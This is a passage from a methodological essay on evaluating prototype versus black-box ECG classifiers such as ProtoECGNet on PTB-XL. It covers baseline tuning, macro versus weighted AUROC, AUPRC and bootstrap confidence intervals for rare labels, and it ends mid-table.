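The prototype networks improved relative to the black box in every row, and on dogs they went from well behind it to slightly ahead. Tuning may not explain most of this improvement, because on all six bird backbones the first settings tried with cosine similarity did better than the best settings found with distance. Willard and colleagues also don't say how much tuning the black boxes had. If they had much less than the prototype networks, some of the prototype networks' 7.7-point lead with ResNet-50 comes from the extra tuning rather than the prototypes.

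Willard and colleagues also selected networks by their test scores, because earlier papers on the bird photographs had no separate validation set. This raised the reported accuracy from 74.4% to 75.3% with ResNet-34 and from 86.4% to 87.0% with ResNet-50. The networks themselves had not improved. The increase came from picking the version that happened to suit the test photographs, and a baseline chosen on a validation set would not have this advantage.

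Later work from the same research group keeps the systematic search. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) selects the network with the highest validation accuracy after projection, which is sensible because the projected network is the one people would use. Bahng and colleagues used 36 GPU-hours to tune each prototype network for insects, but it isn't clear from their description whether they tuned the black boxes for as long.

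In medical studies, a single untuned setting can change the size of the accuracy gap. Bajcsi and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a prototype network built on the same backbone. On MIAS, a collection with only 113 usable lesions, the black box had an accuracy of 93.4% and the prototype network 78.1% with five prototypes per class. Using ten per class raised the prototype network's accuracy to 81.7%, which would reduce the gap from 15.3 points to 11.7. On the larger DDSM collection, two prototypes per class did best, at 91.8% against 95.3% for the black box. Bajcsi and colleagues reported the results for five prototypes per class on both collections. Because these are test scores, using them to choose the number of prototypes would bias the comparison in the prototype network's favor, but choosing it separately for each collection on validation data would have been fair.

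Better tuning has therefore narrowed the gap in some comparisons and reversed it in others, without showing that prototype networks match black boxes in general. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, still describe comparable accuracy as an unsolved problem, and *This looks like what?* lists it as a direction for future research. The review attributes the gap to the networks' structure, since they rely on a fixed number of fixed-size image patches and ignore how the patches relate to each other.

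### ProtoECGNet's baselines

Sethi and colleagues trained black-box networks for most parts of ProtoECGNet, so their results contain several matched comparisons. The 1D networks slide their filters along time only. The 2D networks treat the recording as an image with one row per lead. The table gives macro-AUROCs. All the prototype networks use the contrastive term.

| Labels and network | Black box | Prototype network | Difference |
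|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rhythm labels, 1D | 0.9403 | 0.9064 | −0.0339 |
| 52 morphology labels, 2D | 0.8872 | 0.9051 | +0.0179 |
| 3 global labels, 2D | 0.8649 | 0.8667 | +0.0018 |
| All 71 labels, 1D | 0.9250 | 0.8977 | −0.0273 |
| All 71 labels, 2D | 0.8990 | 0.9074 | +0.0084 |
| All 71 labels, average of three branches | 0.8982 | 0.9038 | +0.0056 |
| All 71 labels, learned fusion of three branches | none | 0.9132 | unknown |

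Whether ProtoECGNet is more accurate than a black box depends on the baseline. Its final score of 0.9132 is 0.0142 higher than the 2D black box's and 0.0150 higher than the average of the black-box branches, but 0.0118 lower than the 1D black box's.

In the rows for all 71 labels, the prototype layer's effect on the score also differs between the 1D and 2D models. Moving from 1D to 2D lowered the black box's score by 0.0260 and raised the prototype network's by 0.0097. One possible reason is that the 1D prototype branch keeps the averaging over time, while the 2D branches omit it. Song and colleagues later found a loss similar to the one in 1D. When trained on PTB-XL from random initial weights, their black box reached a macro-AUROC of 0.922, and a prototype network with the same backbone reached 0.900.

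The average of the three black-box branches is a weaker baseline than an ensemble, because each label gets its score from only one branch. The baseline's score is the mean of the 71 AUROCs: (16 × 0.9403 + 52 × 0.8872 + 3 × 0.8649) / 71 = 0.8982. ProtoECGNet's learned fusion has a final layer that can use the prototypes of all three branches for every label, which raised the prototype network's score from 0.9038 to 0.9132. ProtoECGNet therefore beats the black-box average by 0.0150, but 0.0094 of that comes from fusion and only 0.0056 remains when neither network uses it.

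The closest structural match would be a black-box fusion network, with the features of three black-box backbones joined into one list and the same kind of final layer fitted to it. Sethi and colleagues report no such network, and its score is hard to guess. If fusion helped the black-box branches as much as it helped the prototype branches, the score would be 0.9076, below ProtoECGNet's. But if one of the three backbones came from the 1D network trained on all 71 labels, the final layer could give the other two almost no weight, and the fused network should score close to 0.9250.

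The training setup mostly favors the prototype networks. Sethi and colleagues first trained 1D and 2D black boxes on all 71 labels and copied their backbones into the prototype networks. They froze these backbones for 10 to 20 passes through the data while the prototypes adjusted, then trained everything together. The prototype networks thus had more training in total. The morphology branch's backbone had also learned from all 71 labels, while the black box it is compared with trained on 52, which could explain some of the branch's lead of 0.0179. The 1D prototype network trailed by 0.0273 despite the same head start, and might have trailed by more without it.

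Tuning was also uneven. Every variant had 200 trials, but Sethi and colleagues tuned the main training and the final layer separately for prototype networks. They also ran 1,000 trials per branch to choose the strengths of the four prototype terms in the loss. If all of these searches ran in full, the final network drew on 600 trials for its branches, 200 for its fusion layer and 3,000 for the loss, compared with 200 for the 1D black box. This ratio of 19 to 1 overstates the imbalance, because a prototype network has more to tune and a trial of the fusion layer takes little compute. The extra trials matter most if very good settings are rare. If only one setting in 1,000 were very good, a random search would find one 18% of the time with 200 trials and 63% of the time with 1,000.

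Some choices may have limited the prototype network's performance. The 1,000-trial searches kept all other settings fixed, and Sethi and colleagues then rounded the results to one set of strengths for all three branches, which may not be best for any of them. They also trained the branches separately and froze them before fitting the fusion layer, so the backbones could not adapt to each other.

The prototype networks could also have benefited from having more candidates. There were ten prototype versions for all 71 labels, counting those without the contrastive term, and three black-box versions. If the best of each group is picked by its test score, the larger group has more chances of a lucky result.

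None of this matters to a hospital, which benefits from higher accuracy even if it comes from better training. The relevant baseline for a hospital is the strongest black box, which may not be the 1D network. Sethi and colleagues used residual networks throughout to keep their comparisons consistent, and acknowledge that newer designs might do better. The 2020 ensemble scored 0.929, which is 0.016 above ProtoECGNet. Song and colleagues obtained 0.930 from ECGFounder without retraining its backbone, which is 0.017 above ProtoECGNet.

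### A ladder of baselines

To find out what causes a loss of accuracy, researchers can build a series of networks, from an ordinary black box to the full prototype network, changing one component at each step. For ProtoECGNet, the series could look like this.

| Step | Network | What the change measures | Macro-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One black-box network for all 71 labels | Starting point | 0.9250 (1D) or 0.8990 (2D) |
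| 2 | Three black-box backbones with a learned fusion layer | Extra backbones | Not reported |
| 3 | The same, with as much further training and tuning as ProtoECGNet had | Training effort | Not reported |
| 4 | Similarities to unprojected prototypes replace the features | Passing on similarities only | Not reported |
| 5 | The four prototype terms join the loss | Organizing the prototypes | Not reported |
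| 6 | Projection onto real recordings | Using real examples | Not reported |
| 7 | A penalty on weights between classes (ProtoECGNet) | Tying prototypes to classes | 0.9132 |

Step 3 is the matched baseline, so the difference in accuracy between steps 3 and 7 is the loss due to the prototype design. Sethi and colleagues' results cover only the two ends of the series. A small overall loss between them could be the net result of a large gain from the extra backbones and a similarly large loss from the prototypes.

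Other studies have tested individual steps. Song and colleagues' comparison with PCLR comes closest to isolating the fourth step. *ProtoSolo* (2025) tested the sixth by training two kinds of prototype network for images with and without projection, and both were more accurate without it. That result may not carry over to other tasks, since Song and colleagues found a slight gain from projection on EchoNext.

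Each network in the series needs its own tuning, because settings that suit one may work poorly for the next, as may have happened when *GRAPE* changed backbones. Each also needs several training runs, since random starting values alone can change the score.

The measured effect of a prototype layer can also depend on whether researchers add it before or after changing the backbone. In Sethi and colleagues' table, for example, the layer lowers the score of a 1D network and raises that of a 2D network. When two components interact this strongly, it is better to train each backbone with and without the layer and report the layer's effect separately for each.

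## Macro-averaged, weighted and per-class AUROC

Each network in the comparison has 71 AUROCs, one for each label. To say which network is more accurate overall, researchers have to combine each network's AUROCs into one number. The two usual ways of doing this give different impressions of how accurate ProtoECGNet is.

### The two formulas

Let A₁ to A₇₁ be a network's AUROCs for the 71 labels, and n₁ to n₇₁ the numbers of test recordings with each label.

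macro-AUROC = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₇₁) / 71

weighted AUROC = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + … + n₇₁A₇₁) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₇₁)

The macro and weighted averages are both the probability that the network gives a higher score for a label to a random recording that has it than to a random recording that doesn't. They differ in how the label is chosen. For the macro average, each of the 71 labels is equally likely. For the weighted average, a label's chance is proportional to the number of test recordings that have it, so a finding present in 1,000 recordings is chosen 1,000 times as often as a finding present in one.

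The macro average suits a cardiologist who wants to know how well a network covers the whole range of conditions. The weighted average is closer to what a hospital needs if it wants to know how well the network ranks everyday findings. The documentation for scikit-learn's widely used `roc_auc_score` function lists macro averaging as the default and weighted averaging as an option.

It also offers a micro average, which pools the scores for all labels into a single ranking. This is a poor choice here because it compares one patient's score for sinus rhythm with another patient's score for a heart attack. A program that ignored the ECG and gave every patient the same scores, high for common labels and low for rare ones, would have a micro-AUROC well above 0.5 but an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for each label.

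### ProtoECGNet's averages, label by label

For each label, Sethi and colleagues published ProtoECGNet's AUROC and the number of positive test recordings. Putting these figures into the formulas gives 0.9132 and 0.9066, which match the reported averages. The labels have 6,090 positives in total, or nearly three per recording. The table groups the labels by how common they are.

| Positive recordings per label | Labels | Total positives | Mean AUROC | Share of macro average | Share of weighted average |
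|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 900 | 2 | 2,637 | 0.911 | 2.8% | 43.3% |
| 100 to 900 | 11 | 1,988 | 0.921 | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 36 | 1,380 | 0.914 | 50.7% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 9 | 22 | 85 | 0.908 | 31.0% | 1.4% |

The two labels in the top row are sinus rhythm, with 1,674 positives, and a normal ECG, with 963. Neither is a disease, but together they make up 43% of the weighted average. The 22 rarest labels make up 31% of the macro average, although they have only 85 positives between them.

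This makes the macro average sensitive to individual patients. Only one test recording has second-degree atrioventricular block, and ProtoECGNet's AUROC for that label is 0.980, so about 44 of the roughly 2,200 other recordings scored higher. If the network had ranked that recording in the middle, the label's AUROC would have been 0.50, lowering the macro average by 0.0068 and the weighted average by 0.0001. One other label, for premature complexes (early heartbeats), also has a single positive recording, with an AUROC of 0.867. If both recordings had been ranked in the middle, the macro average would have dropped by 0.0119, which is as large as the gap between ProtoECGNet and the best black box.

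The weighted average has the opposite weakness. Suppose ProtoECGNet had only guessed on the 22 rarest labels. These include complete heart block, which can be fatal without a pacemaker and in which no signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. The macro average would fall to 0.787, but the weighted average would fall only to 0.901, which is still inside the 95% confidence interval that Sethi and colleagues report for the real network.

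### How the choice of average changes the comparison

Readers might conclude from the macro gap of 0.0118 alone that the prototypes cause a small but real drop in diagnostic performance, but they would probably call the two networks equal if they saw only the weighted gap of 0.0015.

Comparing the macro-averaged and weighted gaps gives some information about which labels account for the losses. The two averages are equal when the labels' AUROCs are uncorrelated with their numbers of positives, a condition that Prati and Johari (2026) give for a related family of measures in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. The same algebra applies to the difference between two networks. Since the gap shrinks when common labels count for more, ProtoECGNet must do relatively worse on the less common ones.

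It is not possible to say which ones, because Sethi and colleagues published label-by-label results for ProtoECGNet but not for the black box. At least two very different patterns would produce both gaps:

| Possible pattern | Black box's average lead on the labels concerned | Black box's average lead on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is mostly on the 22 rarest labels | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| The loss is on every label except sinus rhythm and normal ECG | 0.0125 | −0.013 |

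In the first pattern, ProtoECGNet matches the black box on almost every class, and the exceptions involve so few patients that they may be due to chance. In the second, it is worse at detecting nearly every abnormality, but its weighted average makes up for this because it is better at recognizing normal ECGs. A doctor would have good reason to accept the network in the first case but not in the second.

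The weighted gap would also change between hospitals. Prati and Johari prove that the AUROC for a single label does not depend on how common the label is, as long as the scores of patients with and without it keep the same distributions. But the weights in a weighted average do change with how common each label is. Under the second pattern, the black box's lead would grow from 0.0015 to 0.0055 at a specialist clinic with half as many normal ECGs and sinus rhythms, though neither network had changed.

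The weighted average also depends on how a label is worded. About three-quarters of the test recordings have sinus rhythm. If the label were "not sinus rhythm", its AUROC would be the same, but it would have about 525 positives instead of 1,674. That alone would raise ProtoECGNet's weighted average from 0.9066 to 0.910, an increase of more than twice the weighted gap.

The choice of average also affects the matched comparisons. The table shows the prototype network's score minus the score of the black box with the same type of backbone.

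| Labels and network | Macro difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 rhythm labels, 1D | −0.0339 | −0.0066 |
| 52 morphology labels, 2D | +0.0179 | 0.0000 |
| 3 global labels, 2D | +0.0018 | +0.0732 |
| All 71 labels, 1D | −0.0273 | −0.0224 |
| All 71 labels, 2D | +0.0084 | −0.0016 |
| All 71 labels, average of three branches | +0.0056 | +0.0095 |

For the 2D network trained on all 71 labels, the prototype layer raises one average and lowers the other. The advantage in morphology disappears in the weighted average, which counts common labels more, so it must come mostly from the rarer labels. Of the 52 morphology labels, 14 have fewer than ten positives. The ranking of the prototype networks also depends on the average used. Among the three that use a single branch for all 71 labels, the one with short sliding windows has the highest macro average (0.9091) and the lowest weighted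 average (0.8743). ProtoECGNet scores higher than all three on both averages.

The large weighted gain in the global branch, 0.0732, is weak evidence in favor of prototypes because the black box probably trained badly. Of the branch's 990 positives, 963 are normal ECGs, so the weighted average is almost entirely the AUROC for that label. The two averages imply that the black box scored about 0.83 on normal ECGs and the prototype network about 0.905. On the other two labels, digitalis effect and electrolyte disturbance, the prototype network's mean was lower, at about 0.85 compared with 0.88. However, the untrained backbone that Berger and colleagues used as a baseline, which has random filters, scored 0.891 on normal ECGs in the same test fold, well above the trained black box.

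### Results for individual labels

Berger and colleagues reviewed 28 methods for pretraining ECG networks, published from 2021 to 2025, and found that 25 of the 28 papers used AUROC averaged over labels as their headline measure. Ten gave no results for individual tasks, and 12 gave no confidence intervals for their main results. Only seven reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more than AUROC does on how many of the flagged patients are ill.

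They recommend treating any macro average as a coarse summary and reporting both areas for each label. They also recommend bootstrap confidence intervals, paired comparisons whenever a paper claims an improvement, and excluding labels with too few positive test recordings. If a dataset has dozens of labels, the full results can go in a supplement, with results for the clinically important labels in the main text.

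To test whether this advice matters, Berger and colleagues removed every label with fewer than ten positives from three groups of PTB-XL labels and recalculated the macro averages of the five pretrained networks and the untrained one. The network with the highest macro average changed in one group. The table shows the three best networks for the 19 waveform-shape labels, four of which they removed.

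| Network | All 19 labels | 15 labels with at least ten positives |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| KED | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.855 |

MERL went from first place to third. Its original lead over KED was only 0.002, and one label, nonspecific ST elevation, added 0.018 to that lead in the 19-label average. Three test recordings have this label, on which MERL scored 0.921 and KED 0.585.

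For the 23 diagnostic groups, KED stayed in first place, while D-BETA overtook MERL for second. For the 12 rhythms, the top three stayed in the same order, but the untrained backbone moved ahead of the pretrained network CLOCS. Most of these changes are small compared with the networks' confidence intervals. They show that the original order changed too easily to support the conclusion that MERL is better than KED at judging waveforms, but they don't establish that KED is better.

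Sethi and colleagues follow part of this advice. They list ProtoECGNet's AUROC and the number of positives for every label, and caution readers about labels with fewer than ten positives. Adding a column with the 1D black box's AUROC for each label would show which of the two patterns above is closer to the truth.

Per-class results are also the only way to find a serious weakness in a network with a good average. ProtoECGNet scores 0.997 on complete right bundle branch block but only 0.656 on nonspecific intraventricular conduction disturbance, although both are faults in how the signal spreads through the lower chambers and the second has more positives (79 versus 54). *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives a simpler three-class example in which a model classifies 80 of 100 cases correctly but recognizes only half the cases in one class.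 The guide accepts weighted averages if researchers report the weights, but recommends class-specific results to locate the errors.

### Minimum counts and groups of labels

Removing ProtoECGNet's 22 rarest labels would raise its macro average from 0.9132 to 0.9155. The black box's score on the remaining 49 labels is unknown, so the gap could widen or narrow.

The cut-off of ten positives is convenient, but AUROCs for conditions just above it can be imprecise. A long QT interval, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, has 11 positives in the test fold, and ProtoECGNet's AUROC for it is 0.834, with a confidence interval from 0.632 to 0.981. A higher minimum would make the average more stable but leave out more conditions.

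A minimum count often removes conditions that a doctor would least like to miss. Besides complete heart block, ProtoECGNet's 22 rarest labels include Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra pathway between the chambers can cause a dangerously fast heartbeat. Leaving these labels out of the average is reasonable, provided that researchers say so and don't claim that the network has matched the black box on all 71 labels. One or two test patients per condition are too few to show whether it has.

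Another option is to merge related labels. Berger and colleagues used PTB-XL's standard grouping, which combines the 44 diagnoses into 23 groups and reduces the number of labels with fewer than ten positives from 13 to four. But a common, mild condition can dominate a group. The group for atrioventricular block has 82 positives, and 79 of them are first-degree block, a delay in the signal that usually needs no treatment. A network could miss all three of the more serious cases and still have an excellent AUROC for the group.

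Researchers can also keep the labels separate and average their AUROCs within clinically important groups. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), which covers eight diagnostic classes in retinal photographs, reports one macro-AUROC for all eight and another for the three rarest named diseases, each affecting 2.9% to 4.2% of eyes. A similar calculation for ProtoECGNet's nine heart attack labels gives a macro average of 0.895 and a weighted average of 0.915. The weighted average is higher here because the network does well on the common anteroseptal type (0.952) and poorly on some of the rare ones.

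A hospital could also choose its own weights, giving more weight to conditions in which a missed case does more harm. Those weights would be open to dispute, as the usual ones are. The macro average gives a slightly irregular sinus rhythm the same weight as complete heart block, and the weighted average gives it 38 times as much weight.

### Precision-recall area

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the metric most often reported alongside AUROC when positives are rare. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease who are flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The usual estimate of the area is average precision, which ranks patients from the highest score down and takes the mean of the precision values at each positive patient.

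We can calculate average precision for the six invented patients from the explanation of AUROC. Patient A, who has had a heart attack, ranks first, so precision there is 1. Patient B ranks third, behind A and one healthy patient, so precision is 2/3. Patient C ties with another healthy patient, so flagging C means flagging five people, three of whom are positive, and precision is 3/5. The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76.

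If we replace each healthy patient with ten who have the same score, the AUROC is still 0.72, because the share of correctly ordered pairs hasn't changed. But the three precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/23, and the average precision falls to 0.43. A doctor working through the flagged patients would see far more false alarms for each heart attack found.

For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports both AUROC, to measure how well a model ranks patients, and average precision, to measure how many true cases are among its most confident predictions. In an example from PTB-XL given by Berger and colleagues, all six networks had an AUROC of at least 0.973 on complete left bundle branch block, but their AUPRCs ranged from 0.676 to 0.970.

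Many researchers go further and say that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that don't make it. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong, and prove two formulas that show how the measures differ:

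AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

The averages are over the scores t of patients with the disease. FPR(t) is the share of healthy patients who score above t, F(t) is the share of all patients who score above t, and π is the share of patients who have the disease. F(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives mistakes there more weight. Correcting the order of two neighbouring patients improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more when their scores are high.

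The choice between AUROC and AUPRC therefore depends on which mistakes matter, rather than on how rare the disease is. If a false alarm leads to an expensive or risky procedure, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most, and AUPRC is a sensible choice. If the danger is a missed case, ill patients with low scores matter most, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC. They also recommend AUROC for comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them, as is usually the case in research on prototype networks.

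They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favor groups in which the disease is more common. They simulated two groups of patients, with the disease present in 5% of one and 1% of the other. When they repeatedly used AUPRC to choose among random changes to the ranking, accuracy improved for the first group and fell for the second. Using AUROC instead improved accuracy for both. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and results were mixed where the two groups had similar rates.

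These points count against replacing AUROC with AUPRC when deciding whether a prototype network has matched a black box. They don't conflict with reporting both measures for each label, which Berger and colleagues suggest and McDermott and colleagues don't object to.

AUPRC is also harder to interpret, because its chance level is roughly the share of patients who have the condition, rather than a fixed 0.5 as for AUROC. *CODE-II* (2025), which describes a large ECG dataset, therefore suggests dividing the AUPRC by that share. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, an AUPRC of 0.60 is 12 times the chance level.

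This ratio is unreliable for the rarest labels. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out that the expected average precision of a random ranking is higher than the share of positives when the sample is small. With one positive among 2,200 recordings, a random ranking would have an average AUPRC more than eight times the share of positives. With a single positive, average precision is 1 divided by that recording's rank. On the label for premature complexes, D-BETA had an AUROC of 0.970 and an AUPRC of 0.038. Both figures reflect that about 25 recordings without the label scored higher than the one recording with it.

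Averaging AUPRC over labels makes the problem worse, because each label has a different chance level. On PTB-XL, the chance level would be about 0.76 for sinus rhythm and less than 0.001 for second-degree block.

### Fixing the average in advance

Researchers can summarize the same 71 results in several ways: with macro or weighted averages, with or without the rare labels, with labels merged or separate, and by AUROC or AUPRC. If they choose after seeing the scores, they can usually find a summary on which their network looks as good as the baseline. They may do this without intending to mislead, since there is a good argument for each choice.

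Sethi and colleagues chose macro-AUROC as their main measure to match the earlier benchmark study. They also used it on the validation fold to tune their networks and decide when to stop training. But they based their claim of comparable performance on the weighted average, where the gap is smaller, because some bootstrap resamples contain no positives for the rarest labels, which leaves the macro average undefined.

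The macro average is also a noisy measure for tuning. The validation fold has about as few rare cases as the test fold, including one recording with premature complexes and two with a trigeminal rhythm, in which every third beat is abnormal. When researchers use the macro average to pick the best of 200 settings, they partly pick the one that happened to rank those few recordings well.

A plan written before testing could avoid most of these problems. For PTB-XL, it might make macro-AUROC over labels with at least 20 positives the main measure and the weighted average a secondary one, and list the dangerous conditions to report individually, however few positives they have. Another team might choose differently, but readers would know that the results had not influenced the choice of measures.

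## Measuring the uncertainty of an averaged AUROC

Even when researchers choose the average in advance, the score depends partly on chance. ProtoECGNet's macro-AUROC of 0.9132 comes from about 2,200 test recordings and one trained version of the network. Testing on other patients would have given a different score, and so would another training run, which starts from different random weights and goes through the training recordings in a different order.

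An averaged AUROC depends on both the training runs and the patients in the test set, and researchers have to measure these two sources of uncertainty separately. Training a network ten times and testing every version on the same patients shows how much the score varies between training runs. But if those patients happen to be easy to diagnose, all ten scores will be too high, however closely they agree. Resampling the test patients shows how much one network's score depends on who was tested, but not whether another training run would produce a worse network.

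A hospital that installs a trained network needs to know only how much the AUROC varies with the sample of patients, because it will never retrain the network. Anyone who claims that prototype networks in general match black boxes also needs to know how much the AUROC varies between training runs, since that claim covers networks that nobody has trained yet.

### The standard error of one AUROC

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. For the AUROC of a single label, Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives an approximation that needs only the AUROC itself (A), the number of test recordings with the label (k) and the number without it (n):

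SE² = [A(1 − A) + (k − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (k × n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ are exact only if the scores follow exponential distributions, so the result is a rough guide. The table shows the result for an AUROC of 0.9 and 2,200 test recordings.

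| Positives | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | ±0.40 |
| 10 | 0.065 | ±0.13 |
| 100 | 0.021 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | ±0.01 |

When positives are few, the standard error at this AUROC is about 0.21/√k, where k is the number of positives, so halving it takes four times as many positives. Adding negatives hardly helps, because 2,000 are already enough to establish where each positive ranks. The remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing whether those few positives are typical of the condition.

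Sethi and colleagues published bootstrap intervals for many of ProtoECGNet's labels, which makes it possible to check the formula.

| Label | Positives | AUROC | Interval from the formula | Published bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 963 | 0.930 | 0.918 to 0.942 | 0.919 to 0.940 |
| Nonspecific intraventricular conduction disturbance | 79 | 0.656 | 0.589 to 0.723 | 0.591 to 0.718 |
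| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 12 | 0.974 | 0.911 to 1.037 | 0.957 to 0.988 |
| Long QT interval | 11 | 0.834 | 0.686 to 0.982 | 0.632 to 0.981 |

The two methods agree well for the common labels. For right ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's lower right chamber, the formula gives an interval four times as wide as the bootstrap's, with an impossible upper limit above 1. The network ranked all 12 of those recordings high, but its rankings of the 11 long QT recordings varied much more. The formula cannot account for this difference because it uses only the average. But the 12 patients may look consistent by chance, in which case the bootstrap interval is too narrow.

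The standard error of the macro average follows from those of the labels, if we treat their errors as independent:

SE(macro) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₇₁²) / 71

With ProtoECGNet's published AUROCs and counts, the standard error of the macro average is about 0.008, which gives a 95% margin of ±0.016. The 22 rarest labels make up 31% of the macro average but account for about 85% of its variance. The same calculation for the weighted average gives ±0.0055, close to the ±0.0064 that Sethi and colleagues obtained by bootstrap. The macro margin is a rougher estimate because it depends mostly on the labels for which the formula is least reliable, but the macro average is probably at least twice as uncertain as the weighted one.

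### Resampling patients

The bootstrap needs no separate formula for each measure, and it automatically accounts for errors that several labels share. The following steps adapt those in UCSB Library's *Bootstrapping*, a programming tutorial, to a test set in which some patients have several recordings.

1. Run the trained network once on every test recording and save its scores.
2. Draw a resample of patients with replacement, and include all of a patient's recordings each time that patient comes up.
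3. Calculate the AUROC for each label from the saved scores, and average them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Drawing patients instead of recordings matters because two ECGs from one person resemble each other. If the eight test recordings with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome came from only three people, drawing recordings would treat them as eight separate pieces of evidence, and the standard error could be too small by a factor of up to √(8/3), or about 1.6. The effect is probably modest in PTB-XL as a whole, which averages only 1.16 recordings per patient.

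In long-term monitoring, resampling windows instead of patients can make the standard error far too small. Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification*, divided continuous ECGs into 30-second windows. One of their datasets has 84 patients with at least 24 hours of recording each, or about 2,900 windows per patient. If a network did equally well on all of a patient's windows, resampling windows would make the standard error more than 50 times too small. Wang and colleagues avoided this by resampling patients 10,000 times.

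### Resamples that miss a label

AUROC can only be computed for a label with at least one positive and one negative. If a label has k positives in a test set of N recordings, a bootstrap resample contains none of them with probability (1 − k/N)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵏ. For a label with one positive, this probability is about 37%.

The table uses the published counts for ProtoECGNet's test fold. The calculation assumes that the labels are independent. It samples recordings rather than patients because the counts per patient are not published.

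| Positives per label | Labels | Chance that a given label is missing | Chance that all these labels are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 13.5% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| 4 to 9 | 8 | 1.8% or less | 97.1% |
| 10 or more | 49 | 0.005% or less | 99.99% |

Multiplying the values in the last column together gives 9.9%, so about one resample in ten contains all 71 labels. On average, a resample is missing two labels. Roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 resamples that Sethi and colleagues drew would therefore have had no macro-AUROC.

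They therefore calculated intervals for the weighted average instead. They weighted each label by its number of positives in the resample, so a label with no positives gets zero weight. This is mathematically sound, but it leaves their main measure, the macro average, without an interval.

Resamples with no positives for a label may also explain why they give no interval for 23 labels. They say this happens when a label has a single positive, but that is true of only two of the 23. All 23 have ten positives or fewer, which would fit if their program returned no interval whenever even one of the 10,000 resamples had no positives for the label. For a label with ten positives, this happens in only about one resample in 22,000, but there is still a 36% chance that it happens at least once in 10,000 resamples. If so, skipping those resamples would have produced intervals for all 23 labels, though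 not necessarily trustworthy ones.

### Repairing the bootstrap

Researchers who want an interval for an average that includes rare labels have several options, and each distorts the result in some way.

| Repair | Method | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw | Discard any resample that lacks a label, and draw again | Rare positives appear too often, and a lone positive is in every resample |
| Stratify | Draw each label's positives and negatives separately, in their original numbers | The same lone positive is always present, and the numbers of positives cannot vary |
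| Exclude rare labels | Average only the labels with, say, ten or more positives | The result doesn't cover the excluded conditions |
| Use the weighted average | Give each label a weight equal to its positives in the resample | The interval belongs to a different measure, in which rare labels hardly count |
| Average the labels present | Leave missing labels out of that resample's macro average | Each resample averages a different set of labels |

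Stratifying is also harder with ECGs, because one recording can have several labels. If a program draws the positives for each label separately, it no longer keeps a recording's labels together, and the interval doesn't account for errors that the labels share.

The main problem with redrawing and stratifying is a label with only one positive recording. Its AUROC is the share of other recordings that score lower than the positive one. Drawing the positive recording three times doesn't change that share, and drawing a different set of negatives changes it only slightly. The interval is narrow because every resample has the same patient as its only positive.

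In Berger and colleagues' results for PTB-XL, the pretrained network KED had an AUROC of 0.97 for premature complexes, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.98, but only one test recording has that label. Three recordings have nonspecific ST elevation, for which KED had an AUROC of 0.59, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.94. The first result looks far more certain, though it rests on fewer positive recordings. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.97 from one positive recording has a standard error of 0.12.

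A stratified bootstrap underestimates the variance due to the positives, but less so as their number grows. With k positives, it captures on average only (k − 1)/k of that variance, which is none with one positive, half with two and 90% with ten.

Excluding rare labels avoids these misleading intervals. In PTB-XL, dropping the 22 labels with fewer than ten positives would leave fewer than one resample in 8,000 incomplete and, by the formula, reduce the margin on ProtoECGNet's macro average from ±0.016 to ±0.009. Berger and colleagues observed a similar effect when they removed four of the 19 waveform-shape labels. The width of KED's interval fell from 0.048 to 0.030 and D-BETA's from 0.047 to 0.027, while MERL's stayed at 0.027.

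For a headline result, exclusion seems the best of these options, because no method of resampling one patient can show how a network would perform on another patient with the same condition.

### The PTB-XL benchmark's intervals

To keep the rare labels, Strodthoff and colleagues discarded any resample that was missing a label and redrew until they had 1,000 complete ones. With the current counts, that would take about 10,000 draws. They saved these resamples and used them for every network.

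Their two best single networks on all 71 labels both have a macro-AUROC of 0.925 ± 0.008, or an interval from about 0.917 to 0.933. The margin is the distance from the score to the farther end of the interval. The table gives these networks' macro-AUROCs on different groups of labels.

| Labels | Number | inception1d | xresnet1d101 |
|---|---|---|---|
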